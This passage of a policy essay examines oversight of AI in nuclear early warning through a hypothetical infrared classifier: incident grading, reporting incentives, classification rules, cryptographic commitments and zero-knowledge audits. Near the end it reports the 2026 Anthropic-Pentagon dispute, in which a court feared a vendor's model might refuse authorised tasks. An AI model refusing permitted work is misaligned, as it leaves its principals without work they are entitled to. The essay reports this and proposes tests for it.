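The last of these is a near-miss clause. The section would also cover vulnerabilities, which are exploitable weaknesses or systemic problems that could affect a system's performance, integrity or safety. The official would sort each report by whether it needs a response across the department, within the programme or locally. If a report needed a department-wide response, the programme would have to write a corrective plan and show that it had made any fixes before it continued using the system. Congress would receive yearly totals and trends from 2027 to 2031.

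Section 1513 of the same text comes closer to covering decision support than any law in force. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. Twice a year until the end of 2032, the Pentagon would have to report which systems it had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. A briefing tool that helps a commander weigh nuclear options would almost certainly be covered. Curlew is a harder case, because the examples in the text (planning, developing targets, choosing weapons and recommending attacks) all concern using force rather than warning of it.

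Section 1512 would create a registry of versions, performance and security, but only for AI on platforms that serve many parts of the department. Curlew runs on a system built for a single mission, so it would not be listed. The section would also require a yearly report on progress towards deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. If Congress enacts both sections, the committees could compare how fast the Pentagon is adding models with how often they fail.

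The Senate bill is stricter on weapons. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, it would write the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI capabilities into law, with standards for human judgement, testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central repository of incident reports. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision by Senator Mark Kelly to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The committee's summary does not mention nuclear systems in this context.

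The House Armed Services Committee's strategic forces text, the nuclear part of the House bill, contains no rule on AI in nuclear command and would reduce reporting. Section 1633 would require a report on the nuclear stockpile, delivery systems and command and control every four years instead of every two. If Curlew's contractor kept retraining every quarter, it would produce 16 versions between reports. The accompanying committee language requests a briefing by March 2027 on satellite terminals that would use AI to combine missile-tracking data. The request covers delay, cost, security and testing, but not specifically how often the software would track a nonexistent missile.

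None of this was law in early December 2026. In July, Senate Democrats blocked debate on their chamber's bill, partly because of the war with Iran. The House passed its version, which included the incident programme, on July 22, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that House leaders also arranged to attach a disputed voting law to the bill. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's because the full Senate had not passed one.

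Senator Tim Kaine expected the defence policy and spending bills to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. That could mean a further wait, since government funding was due to run out after December 11 and negotiators were discussing a stopgap into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). No final text of the policy bill was apparent by then. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, both versions lapse.

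### Britain, France and the European Union

Britain grades safety events at its nuclear bases from A to D by how much radioactivity escaped or could have escaped, and ministers have given Parliament the totals. French operators of military nuclear installations report safety incidents to a government delegate for defence nuclear safety. Both schemes are about radiation, so neither would cover a false missile alert.

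Neither country is known to have published a requirement to report AI faults in nuclear decision support, and the same is true of Russia, China, India and Pakistan. Any of these countries could have a classified requirement.

The European Union's AI Act has the most specific deadlines. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report a serious incident within 15 days, a death within 10 and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2. Military systems are exempt. Even two days would be far too long for a false warning that might recur within the hour, but the principle of allowing less time for worse events still applies.

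### Broken Arrows and software faults

American forces already use code words to grade mishaps with nuclear weapons, so that whoever picks up the phone knows at once how serious the event is.

| Code word | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Nucflash | A possible detonation, an unauthorised launch or a similar event that could create a risk of nuclear war |
| Broken Arrow | An accident without that risk, such as a fire or a release of radioactive material |
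| Empty Quiver | The theft, seizure or loss of a weapon |
| Bent Spear | A significant incident that falls short of an accident |
| Dull Sword | A lesser safety deficiency, such as damaged equipment |

The aim is to report the most serious events by voice within 15 minutes and in writing within an hour. The system also covers errors that hurt nobody. In 2007, a crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, and another crew flew them to Louisiana. After discovering the error, the air force reported it as a Bent Spear.

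Several features would suit AI. Staff learn the categories before they need them, the deadline depends on the consequences, and staff can make the first call without knowing the cause. But the categories mostly describe the condition or custody of a weapon. In June 1980, false warnings led bomber crews to start their engines, although nothing had happened to any weapon. A false alert from Curlew would be just as hard to classify. Dull Sword might cover a fault in software that interacts with a weapon, which a warning classifier does not do.

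A fault in a model is present in every copy, whereas a damaged trolley endangers only the weapon on it. Even a harmless software error at one site can therefore be a warning for all the others, so the illustrative grades below depend on how far the error travelled and how many systems share the fault.

| Grade | What happened | First report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Because of the error, forces changed their readiness, leaders joined a conference or an order failed to arrive | By voice within 15 minutes | The national command centre and higher command, then the certifier |
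| 2 | The error left the site, or the same fault could mislead another site or system | Within 4 hours | Higher command, the certifier and every owner of an affected system |
| 3 | An operator or another check stopped the error on site, and no other system shares the fault | Within 24 hours | The certifier |
| 4 | Testers or engineers found the fault before it caused a live error | Within 7 days | The certifier and the testing office |

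### An alert that the officer rejects

At 2.14 one morning, Curlew version 7 gives a hot spot a launch score of 0.92 and raises a track, a series of detections that the software treats as one moving object. The display reads "one satellite, sun near line of sight, too early for radar detection". The watch officer has seen similar reflections in training. She rejects the track after 80 seconds and does not call the commander. Seven minutes later, when the radar would have detected a real missile, it detects nothing.

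No public American law in force requires her to report this. No weapon was involved and no official waived a rule. The House bill would probably cover it, but only through the near-miss clause. The alert did no harm, and one false alarm in a year is about what the certifier expected when approving Curlew, so the classifier arguably stayed within its limits and lost no reliability. The programme's staff could add that the officer's rejection of the alert shows the safeguards working. But a more tired officer might have passed the alert on, and this is surely a "reasonably foreseeable" circumstance. The event should count as a near miss, but the bill's wording leaves room for dispute, and nobody should have to argue about it in the middle of the night.

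Under the illustrative grades, the officer does not have to settle that argument. A false alert on a live system is reportable whatever happened next. She files it as grade 3, because the error never left the room. The system attaches most of the records itself:

- the images with their hashes, and the satellite's latest calibration,
- the model version, its scores for all four categories and the alert threshold,
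- everything that appeared on the officer's screen, including the explanation, with times,
- the radar's output, and the earliest time at which it could have detected a missile, and
- any change to the sensor, model or display in the previous 90 days.

She adds her decision and one sentence on why she made it. The certifier can look up the training data later through the model's hash, so the report does not need to include the whole lineage record.

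The certifier then checks the inventory and finds that a backup warning centre runs version 7 on images from the same satellite. Its crew would have seen the same false track, so a commander who phoned both centres would have got the same false report from each. The certifier raises the report to grade 2, which sends it to the backup centre and to higher command. The four hours run from this discovery. The officer filed correctly given what she knew, so the upgrade does not count against her.

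The report should lead to a decision within days. Engineers can replay the images with the sun at a different angle, add the short sunlight sequences that an earlier script discarded, and test whether the score falls. Until they finish, both centres can show a warning whenever the sun is near the satellite's line of sight.

The same fault would have been grade 1 if the officer had passed the track to the commander and leaders had joined a conference, and grade 4 if engineers had found it in a test. The cause and the repair would be the same in every case, so the lower grades deserve an investigation too.

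### Errors that nobody reports

A rejected alert is easy to forget, because the officer has done her job and the shift goes on. But rare faults become visible only when somebody counts them. Suppose Curlew really does average one false alarm a year and the alarms occur independently. The chance of four or more in a year is then

1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 1.9%

Four reports in a year would therefore be good grounds for a reassessment. But if officers report only a quarter of their rejected alerts, four false alarms will on average produce one report, and the classifier will seem to be performing as approved.

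The software should therefore open a report automatically whenever an officer rejects an alert. Every month the testing office can compare the number of reports with the number of rejected alerts in the log. A gap would show that staff are deleting reports or that the connection has failed. This method catches only errors that produce an alert, so finding missed launches still requires the comparison with other sensors.

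People also hide mistakes when they expect punishment. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log during the 1983 alarm, though he later explained that he had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. In 2014 the US Air Force discovered that dozens of missile launch officers at Malmstrom base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. The pass mark was 90%, but the Air Force Secretary, Deborah Lee James, said officers felt they needed 100% because commanders used the scores to decide promotions. Officers who think one wrong answer could hurt their careers are unlikely to report near misses.

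The House bill would protect soldiers, civilian staff and contractors who make a good-faith report from retaliation "on the basis of that report alone". This protection is useful but limited, because a commander could still punish an officer for having believed a false track for three minutes, though not for reporting it afterwards.

American aviation goes further by letting pilots report their own errors in confidence to NASA, which has no power over their licences. The regulator also generally does not penalise an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Confidentiality would be hard to copy in a warning centre with 60 officers, since the duty roster shows who was at the desk. A rule on how commanders may use the reports would work better. It could bar them from using a report in promotion or discipline, except where someone acted recklessly or tampered with the log.

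Contractors have a different reason to stay silent, because a record of faults may lose them the next contract. The House bill's ban on adverse contract action has the same limit as its protection for staff. Contracts could pay for incident investigations separately, so that a firm does not lose money each time it admits a fault.

### Thresholds and replies

Words such as "prompt", "significant" and "materially" leave the hardest decisions to people with an interest in the outcome. The House bill gives no criteria for choosing between a local, programme or department-wide response. Only a department-wide response requires fixes before the system stays in use, so those running a programme would have good reason to argue for one of the other two. More would be at risk with Curlew, because switching it off leaves the crew with less warning. The rule should allow an owner to keep a faulty system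 running under stated restrictions, so that grading a fault honestly does not automatically take a sensor out of use.

Numerical criteria are clearer but can be gamed. If the contractor raises Curlew's alert threshold from 0.90 to 0.95, false alarms and reports will fall, but the classifier will miss more launches. Any threshold change therefore needs its own notice, and the yearly assessment should count wrong scores just below the threshold as well as those above it. A few worked examples, such as the rejected track above, would help staff more than a longer definition.

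Other reports fail because nobody acts on them. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the steering committee's work could become a box-checking exercise unless its chairs or members commit time and professional standing to it. They also urge Congress to keep asking about the committee's progress, suggesting that sustained interest from even one or a few members of Congress could keep it among the Pentagon's priorities. Senator Jim Banks requested a staff briefing on the committee in March.

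Congress can also withhold money. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate's bill is full of reporting requirements and limits on officials' travel until they meet set objectives. The contents list of *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026) includes limits on funds until the Pentagon reports on how it will acquire an airborne command post and how it is using its fast route for buying software. Such limits can get a late report delivered but do not ensure that it is useful.

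Whoever receives an incident report should have to reply. The certifier could have ten days to tell the officer's unit whether Curlew's approval stands, stands with restrictions or is suspended, and who will make the repair and by when. If no reply arrives, the report should go automatically to the certifier's superior. The yearly assessment would list every incident still awaiting repair, with its age, so that a committee with only an hour could start with the oldest.

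## Allowing outside checks without revealing secrets

A list of Curlew's unrepaired faults could help a congressional committee decide what to ask the air force, but it could also help a rival decide when to attack. Rules on explanations, records and reports must therefore also specify who sees each item, in how much detail and how soon.

### What each disclosure could give away

Explanations can reveal what a sensor responds to. Suppose the air force published a rule that a hot spot counts as a launch only if it brightens for at least 40 seconds. A rival could then design a missile that burns for 35 seconds. Keeping the rule secret would not be enough if outsiders could submit test images and see which ones raised an alert. They could start with a range of 0 to 100 seconds, test the midpoint and halve the range each time. Ten tests would locate the threshold to within a tenth of a second.

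Lineage records can expose intelligence sources. If Curlew's training data includes recordings of a missile test that the rival thought nobody had seen, the entry for those recordings shows that a satellite was watching that place at that hour. If the files came from an ally or a spy, the entry could help the rival identify the source. Missing entries can also expose weaknesses, since a list with no recordings of the rival's newest missile suggests that Curlew has never learned to recognise it.

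Incident reports can expose weaknesses, such as Curlew's trouble with low sun. Publishing them quickly can also show a rival that its interference worked, for example if it shines a laser at a satellite on Monday and reads about a false alert on Friday.

How much a disclosure helps a rival depends more on its level of detail than on the type of document. A rival can do almost nothing with the fact that Curlew's explanations passed 291 of 300 cases, but if it learned that Curlew misses 9% of launches when the sun is near the line of sight, it could choose its launch time accordingly. Small facts can also become useful to a rival in combination. For example, a brochure that names a contractor's simulator is harmless until somebody else publishes that simulator's flaws.

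### What secrecy costs

Secrecy reduces the number of people who look for mistakes. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of noticing a flaw and they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 41% with five reviewers and 99.5% with fifty. The real gain from adding reviewers is smaller because people with similar training miss similar things, which is also a reason to worry about relying on a small pool of cleared specialists.

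The pool is small partly because few people understand both AI and nuclear operations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February roundtable of more than 60 specialists. Participants said that policymakers often know too little about current models to write precise rules, while AI developers know too little about nuclear operations to anticipate how their systems would behave in them. A clearance requirement makes it harder for the two groups to teach each other.

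Secrecy also lets the same error persist in several systems. If nobody may see the lineage records of both Curlew and the radar software, nobody will discover that they share a simulation engine, and a contractor that fixed a flaw in one copy could not warn whoever maintains the other.

Outsiders cannot test claims about secret systems. In 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter, in a secret memo later described by Time, that there was no chance that ambiguous computer information would lead to an irretrievable action. He may have been right, but the public could not examine his reasons. The same problem now affects AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, it is not publicly known how any country uses AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command and control.

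### How strong the case for secrecy is

In ordinary software, publishing a flaw usually does more good than harm because the maker can repair it within weeks. But the air force can't replace a satellite's sensor after launch, so a published weakness might remain open to attack for ten years. A rival needs only one such weakness, and its publication can't be undone. Deterrence also gives governments a reason to keep flaws secret. Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter that repeated false alerts could make American command and control look weaker to the Soviets and reduce America's own confidence in it.

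However, a major rival has satellites, spies and test ranges, and may already know a good deal about what fools an infrared sensor. Secrecy most reliably keeps information from legislators, outside engineers and the staff of neighbouring programmes. It also protects officials from embarrassment, and an official who classifies a failure may not be able to tell whether the motive is security or avoiding embarrassment.

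Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different facts. The argument for secrecy is very strong for the exact conditions under which a working sensor fails. It is weak for the testing method, the name of the testing office, the number of overdue repairs or the fact that an independent review took place, because a rival gains little from this information and a legislature needs it to do its job.

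Many secrets also lose value with time. In October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. GAO reported that another radar had replaced it by May 1981. After that, a rival could no longer exploit the old radar's weaknesses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info* cites the locations of nuclear depots that no longer exist as an example of information that officials could safely release.

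Weapon designs keep their value for much longer, because physics does not change and another state could still build from an old design. The names of spies and their families can stay dangerous for a lifetime. The right period is harder to set for AI models. Version 7 of Curlew may be out of service by next year, but version 11 could have been trained on the same data and have the same blind spot. The air force should therefore tie the release of a fault report to the retirement of the last system with that fault, as well as to a date.

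### How American classification works

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for most American military secrets. It defines three levels of classification, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on the damage that disclosure could do. The Information Security Oversight Office supervises the system, and its *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* shows that the order was still in force in August 2026.

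An official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe that damage. The order forbids classification if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, but this rule creates no right that a court can enforce, according to the text reproduced in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*. Curlew's owner could easily describe the damage from publishing error rates for each sun angle, but would find it much harder to describe any damage from announcing that an outside office had tested the classifier.

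Staff follow classification guides, which list what to classify and at what level. Agencies were using more than two thousand of them when the order appeared, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A guide for AI in strategic forces could state that pass marks, counts of overdue repairs and the names of testing offices are unclassified. Without such a guide, a cautious officer will probably mark the whole report secret.

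The order also says that no information may stay classified indefinitely. Members of the public who know enough about a document to request it can ask an agency to review it for release. If the agency refuses, they can appeal to a panel of senior officials and experts.

Restricted Data is a separate and stricter category under the Atomic Energy Act. The Code of Federal Regulations' *10 C.F.R. Part 1045* defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, except data that officials have removed from the category. Such data is classified automatically. Under the U.S. Code's *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, officials declassify it only after determining that publication would pose no undue risk. A related category, misleadingly named Formerly Restricted Data, is still classified and mostly concerns how forces use weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy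 Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”* explains.

Curlew learns from recordings of foreign missiles, so most of its records would probably fall under the executive order. Software that predicts how warheads age would learn from Restricted Data. Because a model can sometimes reproduce its training data, its weights would probably need the same protection as that data.

Restricted Data can also delay the release of everything stored with it. *10 U.S.C. § 6231* requires the Department of Energy to check its documents for Restricted Data before releasing them and limits automatic declassification. An owner should therefore put Restricted Data in a separate annex, so that one paragraph about a warhead does not delay the release of the rest of a lineage record.

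A special access programme adds a further barrier by admitting only people approved for that programme, whatever clearance they hold. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* bars the Pentagon from starting one until 30 days after notifying the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses. If the Secretary of Defense decides that including certain details in a required report would harm national security, he can withhold them from the full committees but must give them to the committees' chairs and senior minority members, at most twelve people.

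Congress would learn little from these notices about whether an AI system works. Until 31 December 2021, according to a note in the Code, the law also required annual reports on special access programmes, which covered costs and milestones but not test results. Presidents have also disputed the duty to give notice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2017) quotes President Trump's objection to a similar 30-day rule in a spending act. He wrote that his authority over such information came from the Constitution, not from Congress, though he expected to give notice in most cases.

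Applied to Curlew, the system would give five groups very different access.

| Who | What they could see | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Programme staff | Whatever their own task requires | The records they need belong to another programme |
| Independent testers | The model, its logs and its test results | They need a clearance and approval for the programme |
| Inspectors general | Almost any record in the department | The Secretary of Defense can halt an audit to protect operations or intelligence, though Congress then receives notice |
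| Congressional committees | Reports, briefings and closed hearings | Only committee leaders may receive the details, and they may lack technical staff |
| The public | Unclassified reports and documents released later | Redactions, delay, and not knowing what exists |

Testers are in the weakest position if the programme they are testing decides whether to admit them. An office outside the programme should approve their access before development starts, because clearing a new reviewer after an incident could take months.

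### The Senate's report of October 1980

Hart and Goldwater showed that a detailed public report on nuclear warning failures is possible. The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked them on 20 June 1980 to investigate that month's false alerts. They delivered classified and unclassified versions of their report 111 days later, and asked the committee to print the unclassified one.

The public version disclosed a great deal. It named the main radars and explained that only the satellites and the Pave Paws radars sent data directly to all four command posts, while the other sensors reported through NORAD. It gave the number of conferences held to evaluate warnings, identified the faulty circuit and listed the repairs. It called one display component "unreliable" and said that the plan to bypass it had no funding yet. The senators also asked whether crews could have coped with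 a real attack if false data had arrived first, which would have interested Soviet planners too.

Brown's secret memo of 7 June to President Carter, which the Department of Defense has since released, shows what the public version left out.

| | Public report | Secret memo |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Not mentioned | For six seconds, one command post's screen showed 2,020 missiles and another's showed 9,000 |
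| Size of the false attack on 3 June | Two missiles, then "an increased number" | 2, then 200, then 2,020 on one screen, and 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed on another |
| When bomber crews got the order to start engines | "Shortly after" the first indication | In less than two minutes |
| When the Pentagon's screen showed missiles | "After another interval" | Twelve minutes after the first false display |
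| When the last conference ended | No time given | After 32 minutes |

The timings are the easiest omission to defend, because an attacker would have learned from them how quickly the bomber force reacted. The size of the imaginary attack seems much less useful to an enemy. Leaving out the alert of 28 May is the hardest to justify. It came from the same component as the June alerts, and including it would have shown readers that the fault had appeared six days before it sent crews to their bombers.

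The senators may have covered it in the classified version, or nobody may have told them. Brown had promised Carter to be "brutally honest internally" but to pursue repairs "with a minimum of publicity". His memo was marked so that its classification would not be reviewed until June 2000. The public learned of a third alert only when the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reported it from declassified records.

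Publishing the senators' work allowed others to check it. The senators had recommended exempting warning computers from the government's normal purchasing rules, which they blamed for delays and obsolete equipment. The following May, GAO reported that it had found no link between those rules and NORAD's computer problems, and called a special exemption unwarranted. It blamed fragmented management and an order to use standard computers that did not suit the job. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Failures of the North American Aerospace Defense Command's (NORAD) attack warning system* (1981) records two days of hearings that followed.

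Readers can also find mistakes by comparing the documents. GAO's list includes a 6 June threat assessment conference, the second of three levels of alarm. The Senate's list does not, and Brown's memo mentions only a lower-level conference that day.

People on opposite sides have since used the facts published in the report. The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* pointed out that a Pacific Command aircraft had taken off after NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat. About forty years later, an opinion article in Warrior Maven cited the report's finding that no missile attack conference, the highest level, had ever taken place, and argued that claims of a near miss were exaggerated.

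The Pentagon did not fix everything after the report. Bowsher (1985), in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testified as head of GAO that false events had not stopped. NORAD and the other command posts still processed data differently, so the same input could produce different assessments. The air force had recognised this problem in 1980, but about half of the differences remained five years later.

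In 1982, a House committee recommended quarterly progress reports. The Pentagon replied that this was "a little much for us to do", and Bowsher found no evidence that Congress was receiving them. In 1991, GAO's *Modernization Costs for NORAD's Computers Understated* found that the replacement system would cost at least $360 million more than Congress had been told. One good public report can start scrutiny, but officials also need a continuing duty to report, and someone must be watching for when the reports stop.

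### Five ways to let outsiders check

Bowsher gave public testimony and then presented his detailed assessment in a closed session. Waiver notices under section 1061 can likewise include a classified annex. Four other methods can supplement reports that separate public from classified material in this way.

| Method | What outsiders get | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Public report with a classified annex | The main facts, and knowledge that more exists | The public part misleads by leaving something out |
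| Cleared independent reviewers | A judgement by people who have seen the secret evidence | The agency picks friendly reviewers or withdraws their access |
| Public standard with secret results | The test, the pass mark and the tester's name | The secret test cases are too easy |
| Delayed release | The full record, years later | Officials extend the delay, or the facts arrive too late to matter |
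| Cryptographic commitment | A way to show that nobody has changed the record since a given date | The record was wrong or incomplete from the start |

The first two methods work better together. A cleared reviewer could read both layers of a report and sign a public statement that the secret layer contains nothing that would change the report's main conclusions. In 1980, such a reviewer would have had to decide whether readers could understand the June alerts without hearing about 28 May. Reviewers should serve fixed terms so that the agency can't remove them for an unwelcome answer. They should also be able to say publicly that they disagree, even if their reasons stay secret.

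A public standard with secret results suits the 300-case explanation test. The air force could publish the procedure and the pass mark of 285, keep the cases sealed and announce only whether each version passed. Outside researchers could then criticise the test without learning what causes Curlew to make errors. A cleared reviewer would have to judge whether the cases were hard enough, because the outside researchers could not see them.

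Accident investigations offer another model. Hartinger compared the board that investigated NORAD's 1979 alert to one that investigates aircraft accidents. After a serious crash, the US Air Force usually runs two inquiries. One promises witnesses confidentiality so that they will speak freely, and the other produces a report for release. A similar arrangement for false warnings would let an officer admit in confidence that she had misread a display, and still let the public learn that the display was confusing.

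### A commitment, step by step

A cryptographic commitment lets the air force fix the contents of a record now and show it to an inspector later. It uses the same kind of hash as Curlew's lineage record. For example, Curlew's owner could commit to the number of false alarms in 2026.

1. The owner writes the record, m: "Curlew version 7, 2026, four false alarms".
2. A computer generates a long random number, r, which the owner stores with the record and keeps secret.
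3. The owner joins the two and calculates the hash, c = SHA-256(r, m). Say that c begins with 71fa.
4. The owner publishes c on a date fixed in advance, in an official journal that the air force can't alter.
5. Two years later, a cleared inspector receives m and r in a secure room, calculates the hash on her own computer and compares it with the published one.

If somebody has since changed "four" to "one", the codes will not match. Outsiders who see the code learn nothing about the number of false alarms.

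Without the random number r, a rival who guessed the wording could hash the statement with zero false alarms, then one, then two, and find the match in less than a second. If r has 256 random bits, the rival would also have to guess r from 2²⁵⁶ possible values, which is far beyond any computer.

The same method can cover many records with one published code. Take four incident reports, A to D. The owner calculates a hash for each, using a different random number every time, then hashes those codes in pairs and finally hashes the two results together:

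h(AB) = H(h(A), h(B)), h(CD) = H(h(C), h(D)), and root = H(h(AB), h(CD))

The owner publishes only the root. If the inspector asks for report C, she receives that report, its random number, and the codes h(D) and h(AB). From these she can recalculate h(C), h(CD) and the root, and she learns nothing about what A, B and D contain. This structure is called a Merkle tree, after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. With 1,024 reports, she would need only ten extra codes to check any one of them.

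The inspector has to choose which reports to open, because the owner would pick the flattering ones. If someone falsified 30 of 1,000 reports before the owner published the root, an inspector who opens 100 at random and compares them with the original sensor data has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 30. She needs the sensor data because the falsified reports would pass a hash check.

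An owner could still cheat in other ways. He could publish several roots for the same year, each covering a different version of events, and later open the most convenient one. A rule of one root per year prevents this. He could leave out an incident, which the inspector can detect only from a separate source, such as the log of rejected alerts. He could also claim to have lost the random number, so the rules should treat a commitment he can't open as a failed inspection.

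### What zero-knowledge proofs could add

An inspector who opens a commitment sees the secret record. A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner convince her that a statement about the record is true without revealing anything else. For example, the air force could publish a commitment to version 7's weights and another to the 300 sealed test cases. It could then prove that this model gives the right answer in at least 285 of those cases without showing anyone the weights or the images.

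In outline, the owner's software turns the model's calculation into a long list of equations and commits to all the intermediate numbers. Many systems then encode these numbers as a polynomial, a formula whose value would change at almost every point if a single number were wrong. The inspector's software picks a point at random and checks whether the equations hold there. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If the software picks from 2¹²⁸ points, the chance that a false calculation passes this check is about 3 in 10³³. Further randomness hides the original numbers.

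Generating a proof takes far more computation than running the model. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At that speed, proving 300 test cases would take up to 75 hours, which is practical for an audit but too slow during an alert. Leading language models are much larger, so proofs for them would probably take longer.

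Proving how a model was trained is harder still. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues took 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image network with 10 million parameters, using 16 images per step. If Curlew were that size and each of its sequences counted as one image, a single pass through its 60,000 sequences would be 3,750 steps and take 39 days to prove. Training usually takes many passes, and Curlew's contractor retrains it every quarter. Later systems may well be faster, but proving the training of a leading language model is still a long way off.

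Even a perfect proof would not show that the sealed cases had correct labels, or that the warning centre runs the model described in the proof. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that nobody can tell what a computer is doing without viewing the code running on it, and that a determined adversary could disguise the purpose of that code. For checks within one country, using a cleared inspector with access to the live system is simpler and can answer more questions. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth developing for cases where no acceptable inspector exists.

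### Vendors' secrets and the Anthropic dispute

Trade secrets, as well as classification, obstruct reviewers. An air force tester with a Top Secret clearance has no automatic right to see a company's model weights or training data. The company's engineers may lack the clearance to see the documents on which their model failed, so neither side can investigate the failure fully.

Trade secrecy is an easier obstacle to remove than classification. A company mainly wants to keep its methods from competitors, and an inspector who signs a confidentiality agreement can examine them without exposing them. A vendor could also deposit a copy of its model with an independent custodian, who would let testers run it but not copy it. But the government has to get these rights into the contract before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale.

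The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how much a contract can leave unsettled. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He demanded that Anthropic accept such a term by 27 February, and the company refused.

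On 3 March, Hegseth determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but said the law depends on what the company does, not why.

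Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. In a separate case in California, Judge Rita Lin had ruled against the government in August, finding no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The appeals court said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions, because its own case involved a different law that did not require a bad motive. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes both Henderson's and Lin's opinions. After the appeals court ruled, Anthropic said it was considering further review.

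Neither the contract dispute over allowed uses nor the rulings on whether the government could exclude a vendor determined what an inspector may see. A contract term that permits any lawful use does not require the vendor to disclose training data, explain outputs, give notice of a new version or help investigate a fault. It is also no evidence that the model will carry out a lawful request. If the contract instead bans certain uses, a vendor that can't see inside a classified network may be unable to tell whether its customer is respecting the ban.

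Some of the disagreement was about facts that testers could have examined. They could fix a version of the model by its hash, give it several hundred authorised tasks, record every refusal and repeat the test before accepting an update. This would not settle whether a company should be able to limit how the military uses its model. It would show whether a particular version refuses particular tasks, and it would make a hidden change much harder. Besides fixing the version and requiring notice of changes, a contract for a critical system could require the vendor to

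- list the kinds of request that the model is built to refuse,
- give cleared testers access to the model and to records of its training data, under a confidentiality agreement, and
- help investigate incidents, and keep supporting the fixed version while the government replaces it.

The last duty matters because a dispute can force a change faster than testers can approve one. The reports do not say whether any nuclear system used Claude. But a nuclear command that had to replace a model within 180 days and wanted the 30,000 failure-free trials described earlier would have to complete about 167 a day from the day the order arrived.

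Basumallik and colleagues urge Congress to ensure that the Pentagon applies its standards to AI developers uniformly and transparently, "not reactively". The timetable makes that difficult. NSPM-11 gave officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to update their purchasing procedures for the most advanced models, but the section 1533 framework is not due until about eight months later. Contracts signed between those dates could set inspectors' access for years to come, even though the Pentagon would not yet have decided what access they need.

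## Deciding what to tell rival nuclear states

A cleared inspector can read Curlew's records because she answers to the same government as the people who keep them. A rival state has no such inspector, so it relies on spies, satellites, guesswork and whatever the air force's government chooses to tell it about the classifier.

Official remarks leave rival states guessing about how AI is used. According to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), a speech by the director of the Arms Control Association, Admiral Correll told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to Strategic Command's mission because they help interpret vast streams of data. A foreign planner can't tell from this whether the data are supply records, intelligence reports or missile tracks, and a cautious planner will assume they are missile tracks.

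Leaders also have a stake in how well a rival's software works. In November 1979, days after test data had appeared on NORAD's screens as a Soviet attack, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that there should be no errors in such matters. His country would have been the target if the Americans had believed the warning. By the same logic, the United States would be safer if Russian engineers found a flaw that caused one of their classifiers to misidentify sunlight as missiles.

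### Four things a state could offer

Shared definitions are the smallest concession a state can offer. SIPRI's researchers found that the term NC3 covers far more in American usage than in Chinese, so if both governments promised to keep AI "out of NC3", the Americans would be promising far more. The two sides could find such differences by separately sorting the same ten fictional systems into "covered" and "not covered" and comparing their lists. They would probably argue longest over a classifier like Curlew, which informs a decision but does not trigger any action.

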